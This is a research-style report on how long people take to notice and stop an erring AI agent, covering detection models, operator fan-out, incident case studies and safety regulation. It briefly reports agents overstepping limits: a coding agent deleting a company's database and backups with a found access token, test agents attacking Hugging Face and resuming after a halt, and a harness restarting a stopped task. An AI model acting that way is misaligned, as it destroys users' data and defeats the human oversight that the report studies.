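Given the agent's rate and all three intervals, the formula N = r(D + R + S) − c + k can give totals for real situations. The three situations below are a user watching one coding agent, a user who checks in every few minutes, and an operator in charge of ten agents. They share these inputs.

| Input | Low | Typical | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
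| Rate, r | 2.6 calls a minute | 12 | 12 | Measured in the logs of Zhu and colleagues |
| Response time, R | 0.9 s | 3 s | 10 s | Low and typical measured on drivers, high estimated from drivers |
| Delivery time, S | 0.2 s | 1 s | 2.3 s | Low and high measured on Airlock, typical assumed |

The high rate is also 12 because an agent is unlikely to keep up 60 calls a minute for several minutes. The totals assume that the harness cancels nothing and that nothing starts after the stop, so c and k are zero. N is the number of tool calls, so the totals could greatly understate what the agent does if a single call runs a script.

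The agent can't make more calls than remain in its turn. Only one turn in ten in those logs contained 30 or more calls, so the larger totals apply only to long turns.

### A user watching one agent

The low value for detection time, 4 seconds, comes from the experiment in which people stopped a robot. The high value, 140 seconds, is the calculated delay for somebody who reads everything an agent displays and encounters an error one minute into the turn. The typical value, 30 seconds, is an assumption, since nobody seems to have timed people noticing a coding agent's mistake while it works.

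- Low: (4 + 0.9 + 0.2) s = 5.1 s, and 5.1 × 2.6/60 = 0.2 calls
- Typical: (30 + 3 + 1) s = 34 s, and 34 × 12/60 = 6.8 calls
- High: (140 + 10 + 2.3) s = 152.3 s, and 152.3 × 12/60 = 30 calls

An average of 0.2 calls means that the user would usually stop the agent before it started another call. With the 4-second detection time and the other typical values, the total would be 8 seconds, or 1.6 calls. So a user who knows exactly what to look for could stop the agent within one or two calls after a mistake, while a careful reader who has fallen behind could allow about thirty.

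### A user who looks in every few minutes

If the user checks at a fixed interval T and an error is equally likely at any moment, an average of T/2 passes between the error and the next check.

People rarely look at fixed intervals. LibreTexts' *Renewal-Reward Processes and Time-Averages* derives the average wait for irregular ones, using the example of somebody waiting for a bus. Draw a graph of how long an error would have to wait at each moment. Right after a look, the wait equals the whole gap T until the next look, and it then falls in a straight line to zero. Each gap therefore forms a triangle with an area of T²/2. Adding up the triangles and dividing by the total time gives the average wait:

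E[T²] / (2E[T])

The same formula gave the wait for a harness that checks for a stop once per step. E[T²] equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gaps, so the average wait is half the average gap when all the gaps are equal and longer when they vary.

Suppose a user checks on the agent after gaps of 2, 2, 2 and 14 minutes. The average gap is 5 minutes and the average squared gap is (4 + 4 + 4 + 196)/4 = 52, so the average wait between an error and the next check is 52/(2 × 5) = 5.2 minutes. If the user checked exactly every 5 minutes, it would be 2.5 minutes. The 14-minute gap covers 70% of the total time, so 70% of errors fall in it, and their average wait is 7 minutes. With these gaps, 45% of errors wait more than 5 minutes, which never happens with checks exactly every 5 minutes.

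The average gap can be badly misleading when somebody watches closely and then leaves. LibreTexts gives an extreme example in which nearly all gaps are tiny and a few are huge. If one gap in a hundred lasts 100 minutes and the rest last under a second, the average gap is about 1 minute, but the average wait is about 50 minutes.

How irregularly people check on a running agent is unknown. The closest measurement is from Zhu and colleagues, who recorded the time between an agent finishing and its user sending the next message. The median was 1.4 minutes, but the average was 46.7 minutes because some gaps lasted many hours. The gaps include nights and meals, and the agent had already stopped, so they show how irregularly people return to an agent but not how often they check a running one. If people checked running agents in the same pattern, the average wait for a check would be at least 23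 minutes, and more than nine in ten turns would finish in less time than that.

The totals below assume that the user looks at fixed intervals of 2, 5 or 10 minutes. Once she looks, she has to find the error, which takes 4 seconds in the low case and 30 seconds in the typical case, the same as for the watching user. In the high case it takes 240 seconds, about as long as people took to reject a wrong answer when they reviewed an agent's finished work.

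- Low: (60 + 4 + 0.9 + 0.2) s = 65.1 s, and 65.1 × 2.6/60 = 2.8 calls
- Typical: (150 + 30 + 3 + 1) s = 184 s, and 184 × 12/60 = 37 calls
- High: (300 + 240 + 10 + 2.3) s = 552.3 s, and 552.3 × 12/60 = 110 calls

With the irregular gaps from the example, the typical wait grows from 150 seconds to 312, and the typical total grows from 37 calls to 69. The total also depends on the kind of work. An agent that often waits for slow commands averages about 2.6 calls a minute over several minutes, which would reduce the total from 37 calls to 8.

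### An operator with ten agents

An operator who checks m agents in rotation, for s seconds each, returns to each agent every m × s seconds, so an error goes unnoticed for about (m × s)/2 seconds on average. For ten agents at 30 seconds each, that is 150 seconds, the same as for a user who looks at one agent every five minutes. This assumes the operator notices errors only at the start of each check. If the operator also caught errors that happened during a check, the average would be (m − 1)²s/(2m) seconds, which is 19% shorter for ten agents.

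More careful checks also leave the other agents unwatched for longer. If the operator spent four minutes on each agent, a round would take 40 minutes and the average wait would be 20 minutes.

Researchers who study people supervising robots have tried to measure how many machines one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. If a robot has neglect time NT and needs interaction time IT whenever the person returns to it, then:

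Fan-out = NT/IT + 1

An agent that can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention would allow a fan-out of ten.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) measured fan-out as the average number of robots a person kept active, using simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and raced for cash prizes, which were meant to make them try hard. Robots that planned their own way around obstacles reached a fan-out of 9.09 in an open maze and 5.11 in a more crowded one. The simplest robots, which stopped at the first obstacle, reached 1.84 and 1.46.

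When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, so people couldn't keep even one robot busy all the time. A faster robot reaches its next obstacle sooner, so it needs help sooner. Faster AI agents should also reduce fan-out unless they make fewer mistakes.

These limits are probably optimistic for agents that make silent errors. A robot in the maze never damaged anything, and it stopped when it was stuck, so the person could see it needed help, but an agent deleting the wrong files looks as busy as one working well.

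Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that the fan-out formula leaves out the time a machine waits for attention. They add this waiting time, WT, to the interaction time:

Fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

In their experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on an attack mission, in two 30-minute sessions. A drone that needed attention waited an average of 263.7 seconds when the operator did not realise it, and 35.0 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone. Failing to notice caused 63% of all waiting in the calmer sessions and 72% in the busier ones. Including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator.

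The 36% reduction came from the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but some users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

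Operators also need time to solve the problems they find, and agents stop to ask questions. Suppose this work takes up a share ρ of the operator's time. The rounds get only the remaining share, so the average wait for a silent error grows to roughly:

ms / (2(1 − ρ))

If each of ten agents needs one minute of help every 40 minutes, ρ is 25% and the 150-second wait becomes 200 seconds. If ρ is 50%, the wait becomes 300 seconds, and at 90% it becomes 1,500 seconds.

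An agent that asks for help may also have to wait in a queue. If requests arrive at random and each takes b seconds to handle, the average wait is ρb/(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the fraction of time the operator is busy. For one-minute requests, that is 10 seconds when the operator is busy 25% of the time, 70 seconds at 70%, and 270 seconds at 90%. The queue is longer if some requests take much more time than others, for the same reason that irregular checks lengthen the wait. With only ten agents, the formula overstates the longest waits, because an agent already waiting makes no new requests. Cummings and Mitchell also cite research showing that operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time.

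For the totals, the checks last 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and solving problems takes up none, a quarter and half of the operator's time, respectively. The operator finds the error within 4, 30 and 60 seconds of reaching the right agent. All of these figures except the 4 seconds are assumptions.

- Low: (50 + 4 + 0.9 + 0.2) s = 55.1 s, and 55.1 × 2.6/60 = 2.4 calls
- Typical: (200 + 30 + 3 + 1) s = 234 s, and 234 × 12/60 = 47 calls
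- High: (600 + 60 + 10 + 2.3) s = 672.3 s, and 672.3 × 12/60 = 134 calls

The drone experiment gives a rough test of the typical total. If its 264 seconds replace the wait for the next check and the time to find the error, the total would be 268 seconds, or 54 calls. But the 264 seconds may be the sum of several lapses in a session, in which case each lapse was shorter.

These totals count only the calls of the agent that made the mistake. If all ten agents received the same wrong instruction, the operator could discover it at the next check of any agent, after about 20 seconds instead of 200. But ten agents together make 120 calls a minute, so they would make 108 calls in the 54 seconds before the operator stopped them all.

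### Averages and bad cases

The totals so far are averages, and detection times are probably right-skewed, like takeover times. One way to estimate the bad cases is to use the spread from the drone experiment, where the standard deviation of the time spent not noticing was 91% of its average. The table assumes that the user's own time (finding the error, responding and delivering the stop) follows a log-normal distribution with the same relative spread, and that an error is equally likely at any moment between two looks. N exceeds the 95th percentile one time in twenty.

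| Situation, with typical values | Average N | 95th percentile of N |
|---|---|---|
| Watching one agent | 6.8 | 18 |
| Looking in exactly every 5 minutes | 37 | 65 |
| Looking in after gaps of 2, 2, 2 and 14 minutes | 69 | 163 |
| Checking ten agents in rotation | 47 | 83 |

For the watching user, the 95th percentile is 2.7 times the average, because the whole delay depends on how fast one person notices. For a user who looks in every 5 minutes, the average is larger but the 95th percentile is a smaller multiple of it, because the wait ends at the next look. If the user looks in at irregular intervals, that limit no longer applies. Almost no turn contains as many as 163 calls, so the agent would usually finish before the user returned.

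Multiplying an average rate by an average time can also give the wrong average. The two tend to rise together, because an agent that works faster is harder to follow. In general:

E[rD] = E[r]E[D] + Cov(r, D)

Cov(r, D) is the covariance of the call rate and the detection time, which is positive when high rates tend to coincide with long detection times. Suppose an agent spends half its time in a quiet phase, making 4 calls a minute, and its user notices errors in 20 seconds. It spends the other half in a busy phase, making 20 calls a minute, and its user takes 100 seconds to notice errors. The average rate is 12 calls a minute and the average detection time is one minute, so their product is 12 calls. But the agent completes 1.3 calls before the user notices an error in the quiet phase and 33 in the busy phase, an average of 17.

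Even 17 is too low if each call is equally likely to be a mistake. The agent makes five calls in the busy phase for each call in the quiet phase, so five-sixths of its errors happen in the busy phase. Averaged over errors, the agent completes 28 calls before the halt, more than twice the simple estimate.

When an agent writes faster, it makes more calls a minute and its reader's delay gets longer. At 750 tokens a second, a coding agent makes about 18 calls a minute instead of 10, and the delay calculated earlier for somebody who reads everything it writes roughly doubles. If its turn lasted that long, the agent would make about 165 calls during the delay instead of 47. Its actions before halt would increase by a factor of 3.5, although it works less than twice as fast.

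### Which input matters most

The next table varies one input at a time from its low to its high value and keeps the others at their typical values. In this table, the high value for the rate is the burst rate of 60 calls a minute.

| Input changed | Watching one agent (typical N: 6.8) | Looking in every few minutes (37) | Ten agents (47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's rate | 1.5 to 34 | 8 to 184 | 10 to 234 |
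| Wait for the next look | Not applicable | 19 to 67 | 17 to 127 |
| Time to find the error | 1.6 to 29 | 32 to 79 | 42 to 53 |
| Response time | 6.4 to 8.2 | 36 to 38 | 46 to 48 |
| Delivery time | 6.6 to 7.1 | 37 to 37 | 47 to 47 |

The agent's rate has the widest range in all three situations, partly because it multiplies the whole delay and partly because agents differ so much. How much a faster model raises the rate depends on the work. In benchmark tasks, according to *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the model accounts for 71% to 98% of the running time, so doubling its speed would raise the rate by 55% to 96%. In the everyday work that Zhu and colleagues logged, the model accounts for 41%, so the same speedup would raise the rate by about a quarter.

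Among the inputs that depend on people, the time to find the error matters most for a user who is watching. For a user who looks in occasionally, the time to find the error and the wait for the next look matter about equally. The operator's total depends mostly on the length of the round.

Delivery time hardly affects these totals because every value in the table assumes that the stop works, which may not be true if the user can only send a chat message.

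In these figures, reaction time in the narrow sense of R is a small part of the total when nobody is watching. With typical values, R is 3 of 184 seconds (1.6%) for the user who checks every 5 minutes, and 3 of 234 seconds (1.3%) for the operator. A slow response of 10 seconds raises these shares to about 5% and 4%.

The claim doesn't depend much on the assumed intervals. Even if the user finds the error within 4 seconds of looking, which makes R as large a share of the total as possible, she would have to look about every 44 seconds for a 3-second response to make up a tenth of the total. For a 10-second response, she would have to look roughly every 3 minutes. For anyone who checks less often than that, halving R would prevent at most one call in twenty.

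The claim fails for someone watching closely. If detection takes 4 seconds, a typical response takes up 3 of the 8 seconds, or 38%. It also fails for people who see the problem but hesitate. If the user who looks in every 5 minutes spent a minute wondering whether the agent had a good reason for what it was doing, R would be about a quarter of the total, and the agent would make 12 more calls while the evidence was on her screen.

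## Which harms a human stop can prevent

Stopping an agent after 34 seconds may prevent nearly all of the harm or none of it, depending on how soon the harm becomes permanent. Call that time B, the time budget, and count it from the start of the erroneous action to the first effect that nobody can undo. A stop prevents that effect only if:

D + R + S < B

Unlike a driver's time budget, which starts with a takeover request, this one also has to cover detection time.

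If the harness can't cancel a running command, the time for a person to stop it ends when the command starts, even if the damage comes later. Airlock, Zhan and colleagues' system, applies a similar rule automatically. It counts a control as useful only if it can arrive before the harmful action could take effect. By default, it allows 0.4 seconds for arrival, plus a 0.05-second margin.

Average delays can make a stop look more or less useful than it is. The user who looks in exactly every five minutes needs 34 seconds to stop the agent once she looks. If an error becomes permanent after two minutes, she is in time whenever she looks within 86 seconds of the error, which happens for 86/300, or 29%, of errors. Her average delay suggests that she would always be too late, because it is 184 seconds, including an average wait of 150 seconds for her next look. If the error becomes permanent after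 one minute, she is in time for 9% of errors. If it becomes permanent within 34 seconds, she is never in time.

### Harm done in one action

An agent can delete a database, send an email or make a payment with a single call. Once the call starts, a person can stop it only while it is running. Tools took only 0.1 seconds in the median step of the coding logs described earlier, which is faster than anyone can react, so a stop can help only if an earlier step has already revealed the mistake.

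The deletion of PocketOS's database and backups took longer, but probably not long enough for a person to stop it. The company's founder, Jer Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted them in nine seconds with one call to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* drew on the same post, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

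A user who typically needs 34 seconds to react would have been far too late. Someone watching closely who needed only 5 seconds could have pressed the key in time, but the request had already gone to another company's service, and a stop on the user's machine might not have cancelled it.

A user may have had a better chance to stop the agent at an earlier step. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed this. A user who saw the agent pick up an unfamiliar token would have had more than nine seconds to stop it, because that step came before the deletion. The Verge advised caution about the details, since some came from the chatbot's own explanation.

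PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to The Verge. A good backup or an undo function makes some errors harmless even if nobody stops the agent, but the company still had to do without its database until the recovery.

### Harm that accumulates over many actions

When an agent does harm a little at a time, a late stop can still prevent part of it. Let M be the number of harmful actions the agent would take if nobody stopped it. If a person stops it after N of them, the stop prevents M − N actions. As a share of the total, that is:

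(M − N)/M = 1 − N/M

If N reaches M, the agent has finished and the share is zero. The formula assumes that every action after the error does equal harm.

The next table applies it to the three situations calculated earlier, with 12 calls a minute and one harmful effect per call. The person needs 34 seconds in addition to any wait for the next look. The values of M are close to the average, 90th percentile and 99th percentile of calls per turn. Using only the average N would give too little weight to errors just before a look, which the person catches early.

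| Situation | M = 10 | M = 30 | M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching one agent | 32% | 77% | 93% |
| Looking in exactly every 5 minutes | 1% | 15% | 63% |
| Checking ten agents in rotation | 1% | 11% | 53% |

A human stop prevents the largest share of harm when the run is long. Someone who checks only occasionally prevents almost no harm in a turn of ordinary length.

In the smart-home experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the share of harm that a stop could prevent fell quickly when the alert came later. When the alert came before the assistant had read the faulty schedule, blocking the schedule prevented all 20 wrong lamp commands and kept all 45 of the assistant's answers correct. By the time of the later alert described above, 7 of the 20 commands had already taken effect, so even an instant halt could have prevented at most 13 of them, or 65%.

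Much faster automation caused the trading loss at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, on 1 August 2012. The software was an ordinary order router with no AI model. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events. It is a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the commission's findings.

Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth, which still held an old program. That program no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so when customers' orders reached it, it kept sending orders to the market. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million executions in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

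Senior staff noticed large positions building up as soon as the market opened. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit. Engineers then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which set off the old program on those servers too. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

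Most of the delay at Knight came after people saw the problem, because they kept looking for the cause before cutting the connection. In the earlier estimates, response time was only a few seconds. If the loss had grown evenly, at about $10 million a minute, disconnecting after five minutes would have avoided about 89% of it.

Serious harm can also occur when a stop prevents most of the possible harm. If Knight's router had kept trading at the same pace until the market closed, 6.5 hours after it opened, stopping it after 45 minutes would count as preventing 88% of the erroneous trades. The other 12% still caused Knight serious capital problems. For a process that could run indefinitely, the harm already done is a better measure than the share prevented.

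The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gives more exact times for a mistaken order at Citigroup's London business on 2 May 2022. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered 58 million as the quantity instead of the value, creating a $444 billion order. Automatic limits blocked $255 billion of it. The trader overrode the other warnings after seeing a list of 711, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell gradually over the day.

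Selling began at 08:56:40. At 09:07 the trader checked a risk screen, saw a large and growing exposure in the wrong direction, and traced it to the order. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, after several attempts. The trader therefore took a little over ten minutes to detect the problem and up to three and a half more to cancel the order.

By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, automatic controls had suspended $163 billion of orders, and another $24.6 billion was still open to sale. Counted in dollars instead of actions, M is about $25 billion, so the trader's stop prevented 1 − 1.4/25, or 94%, of the remaining harm. That assumes the algorithm would otherwise have sold everything, but other limits might have stopped some of the orders later in the day.

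The formula also overstates the benefit because the harm was not spread evenly over time. A leading index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, before the trader had noticed anything. The FCA says only that the fall coincided with the order, but a stop after 14 minutes was too late to prevent whatever part of it the order caused.

Nobody else alerted the trader. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, found that the team covering for absent monitors did not react to 284 alerts. According to the FCA, members of that team were answering clients' questions about the falling market and calling other desks to find out what had caused the fall. A second monitoring team emailed about the order 20 minutes after the trader cancelled it.

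| | PocketOS | Knight Capital | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm starts | Deletion call | Around the 9:30 opening | 08:56:40 |
| Somebody notices | Too late to prevent deletion | Positions visible at the opening | 09:07 |
| Harm ends | Deletion complete after 9 seconds | Orders stop after about 45 minutes | Trader cancels at 09:10:30 |

### Harm that starts now and is felt later

Some errors cause no harm at first. The inverted login check that an agent wrote at Lovable harmed nobody until an application used it. An agent might also schedule a wrong payment for Friday, or put a mistaken figure in a report that a client will read next week. A person then has hours or days to prevent the harm, so a response time of a few seconds makes no difference.

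The agent has often finished its turn by the time anyone notices a problem, so pressing stop does nothing. Someone then has to cancel the scheduled payment or correct the code, and the time this takes replaces the delivery time, S, in the condition for a useful stop.

Knight had ample time to act on its error but failed to detect it. Its technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, several days before the faulty server did any damage. On the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems began sending automatic emails that named the old program and the router 89 minutes before the market opened, and staff received 97 of them before the opening. The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that a second technician checking the installation could have found the missed server, and that monitoring the emails could have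 prevented the loss.

In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, a warning came before the halt described earlier. According to Zhan and colleagues, monitoring flagged messages between the test agents, but the significance was not apparent at the time, and the run continued. Perez recounts that new agents resumed the activity within two days of the halt, and that OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

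Detection in that case lasted well beyond the first alert, because an alert shortens D only if somebody understands it.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez found that nothing interrupted the system in 972 of 1,213 AI incidents, or about 80%. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. He had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately classify 1,400 of them, and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm.

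People and institutions stopped the system in most of the other 241 incidents. Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34. A technical stop built into the system halted it in the remaining 32.

Perez also judged whether a stop would have been possible in the incidents where none occurred. He classified none of them as impossible to stop in principle. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not in place, because the legal or institutional authority to stop the system was missing in 506 and the technology in 126.

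People or built-in controls stopped 32% of agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue an objective over several steps with limited supervision, compared with 18% of non-agentic systems. In 35 agentic cases a stop was possible but missing, and 30 of those lacked the technology for one. Only 6 of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles or robots, so there are too few cases to conclude much about coding or browsing agents.

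These figures are weak evidence of how quickly people can press a button. The stops Perez counts include Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay within a day and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. Many of the other incidents involved deepfakes, false information or biased decisions, which a user's stop key could not have prevented.

The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but they would often have agreed by chance because most incidents had no stop. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On whether a stop was feasible, the models agreed in 60% of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32. Perez resolved the disagreements with rules he had fixed in advance and decided some of the harder cases himself. He also re-examined 24 cases on which the models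 had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed the classifications of 5.

The database probably makes stops look rarer than they are, because a person who stops an agent before it does any damage has little to report.

### Whether a stop gives false assurance

People disagree about how much protection a human stop provides. One view is that agents act too fast, and through too many connected systems, for people to intervene in time, so a stop button reassures users and regulators but adds little safety. PocketOS is good evidence that this can happen, and Knight is evidence that people may take far too long to end a problem even after they see it. The experiments described earlier, in which reviewers missed roughly half of the errors in finished work, suggest that many users would never press the button.

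Perez criticises the law on stop buttons as too vague. He found that only seven of the forty laws and other governance documents he examined contain binding requirements on stopping. He proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at every point where somebody could halt it, along with safeguards for when the stop fails.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the oversight rules in the EU's AI Act are a poor fit for systems meant to work largely without people, and that intermittent oversight does not give regulators the tools to intervene in what agents do. Their opening example, however, is a slow harm. An agent that Anthropic put in charge of an office vending machine sold metal cubes below cost and gave away discounts, and by the end of the month it had lost money. Somebody checking the prices once a day would have had time to stop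 it.

A more general worry is that AI capabilities will grow faster than people's ability to control them. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe this as a gap between capabilities and control, but caution that neither has an agreed measure and that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate. The paper helps frame the problem but gives no evidence on how often a human stop comes too late.

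The opposite view is that a person usually has time to step in, because most agent work is slow to cause harm, easy to undo or confined to a test environment. The best evidence is Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls appeared irreversible, though the estimate is weighted towards software engineering. Agents also recovered by themselves from about half of their errors in the collection of 1,403 described earlier. However, a test environment does not guarantee that harm is contained, since OpenAI's agents were in one when they attacked Hugging Face.

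Even if only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a turn of 30 calls has about a 21% chance of containing at least one, and a turn of 113 calls has about a 60% chance, assuming irreversible calls occur independently. Most of these calls would be actions the user wanted, such as sending a requested email. But the longest turns, which users are least likely to watch throughout, are also the most likely to include an action that nobody can undo.

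Stopping an agent is useful even when there is no harm to prevent. A user who sees that an agent has misunderstood the task can stop and correct it at any time while the turn is still running. Stopping after 34 seconds saves almost six minutes in a 6.4-minute turn, but only four seconds in the median turn of 38 seconds. About a third of the interruptions by Anthropic's users were corrections of this kind. These figures show that people find stops useful, but they do not measure how much damage the stops prevented.

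The two sides rely on different evidence. Incident reports select for cases where control failed, and usage data mostly cover ordinary work with little at stake. Neither shows whether people give an agent more access because they believe they can stop it, which would make the assurance false. Anthropic's experienced users approved more actions automatically and interrupted more often, which is consistent with relying on the stop instead of approving each action. Relying on the stop is reasonable if the agent deletes files one at a time while the user watches, but not if it can delete them all with a single command.

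## Designing for slow human responses

Engineers who build reactors, chemical plants and cars also have to decide when they can rely on a person to stop a machine. A common rule is to rely on a person only if there is more time available than people have needed in tests or in practice, and otherwise to use an automatic control. This rule applies the condition for a useful stop, D + R + S < B, before the machine runs.

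### Reactors and chemical plants

The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 applies this rule to nuclear operators. According to its statement of purpose, which GlobalSpec reproduces, the criteria help a designer decide whether an operator may carry out a safety action or a machine must do it. The time the plant's design allows has to be consistent with "empirically valid response times".

ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) sets time requirements that an operator's action must meet before the safety analysis can credit it, that is, assume the operator will do it. According to the contents list from ANS, this edition has separate calculations for diagnosis time and action time. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to validate, track and document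 these times.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered making a time criterion mandatory and automating some of the operators' work. *Item B-17* records that NRC staff assumed in 1982 that trained operators fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful period just after an accident begins, and once in 1,000 later on. They assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000. These assumptions were rough, and the staff warned that a more detailed analysis could change their cost-benefit result by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. The NRC closed the question in 2000 without adding a requirement because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

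Automatic controls for AI agents are far less reliable than the NRC staff assumed reactor controls to be. The classifier in Anthropic's approval study missed 11% of the dangerous commands, about a thousand times the failure rate assumed for reactor controls. A reactor control can respond to a measurement such as the water level in a tank, whereas a classifier has to judge whether a command fits what the user wanted.

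Chemical plants often rely on an operator to respond to an alarm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets out what it expects of these plants in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. It treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the operator's equipment as one chain, which can fail at any point. If a company claims that the chain cuts the risk of a major accident by more than a factor of ten, the whole chain, including the operator, counts as a safety instrumented system and must meet a stricter standard.

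*Operator Response Time*, from EEMUA, the engineering association behind a widely used alarm guide, defines the term as the time between the alarm and the moment when action is required to prevent the consequences. The term is easy to misread because it refers to the time available to the operator, like a driver's time budget, and not the time the operator takes. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* likewise says operators should be able to respond before the plant's condition escalates.

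Operators can run out of time if there are too many alarms. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, compares EEMUA's recommended average of 144 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, with actual averages of 900 to 2,000 a day in different industries. In the power industry, the peak was 350 alarms in ten minutes, or one every 1.7 seconds, while the recommended peak is 10 in ten minutes.

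### Cars that stop by themselves

UN Regulation 157, in force since 22 January 2021, covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's help on roads such as motorways, at up to 130 km/h. It specifies exact times for what happens when the car needs its driver.

The car first issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. It must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't take over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand started. It turns on its hazard lights, brakes at no more than about 4 m/s² and stops in the safest place it can reach. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

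Ten seconds is probably enough for most drivers. In the earlier estimate, only one in a hundred young drivers who had been reading would need more than 9.6 seconds. But if the car knows in advance that it will have to hand over, for example because its motorway is about to end, the regulation requires it to issue the demand early enough to stop before that point even if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². The demand must therefore come at least 524 metres ahead, which is about 19 seconds including braking. An unplanned event can leave less time than that, so the car must also be able to brake hard or swerve by itself.

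The car also has to check that the driver is able to respond. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, a head movement or a touch on the controls, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver is unavailable, the car gives a warning, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver who fell asleep could therefore go undetected for up to 30 seconds, and the car could begin its stop as late as 55 seconds after the driver dozed off, or somewhat later if the manufacturer allows more than the minimum 10 seconds after the demand.

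Once the car has stopped, the automation switches off. The car must not move again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start. A similar rule for agents would rule out the kind of restart described earlier, in which a harness resumes a task that somebody deliberately stopped.

### Trading algorithms

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to monitor their trading in real time, with systems that alert staff within five seconds of a relevant event. Staff must then act "as soon as possible", with no fixed time limit. Under a parallel regulation for trading venues, alerts should come as close to instantly as the technology allows. The five seconds is a limit on the software, not an estimate of human reaction time. At the pace of Knight's faulty router, about 7,500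 trades would have gone through before an alert sent at the five-second limit.

The regulation also requires controls that work without human action. Firms must block orders that exceed limits on price, value or volume, and must limit how many messages they send. They also need a throttle that switches the trading system off after an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times. The system then stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If a throttle had stopped Knight's router after, say, 100 trades per customer order, the 212 orders would have led to at most 21,200 trades instead of more than 4 million.

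People still need a way to stop everything at once. The regulation defines this "kill functionality" as the ability to immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders on every market where the firm trades. The firm must also know which algorithm or trader sent each order, which Knight's staff could not quickly establish. Kill functionality can't reverse completed trades, such as the shares Citigroup had already sold in 2022 before the order was cancelled.

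### The pilots of the 737 MAX

A time rule depends on its assumption about what people will do. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) drew on the preliminary accident reports to examine how Boeing had allowed for the pilots' response.

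Both aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On both flights, the sensor reading was wrong. Pilots could halt or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. To stop it permanently, they had to use two other switches that cut power to the motor.

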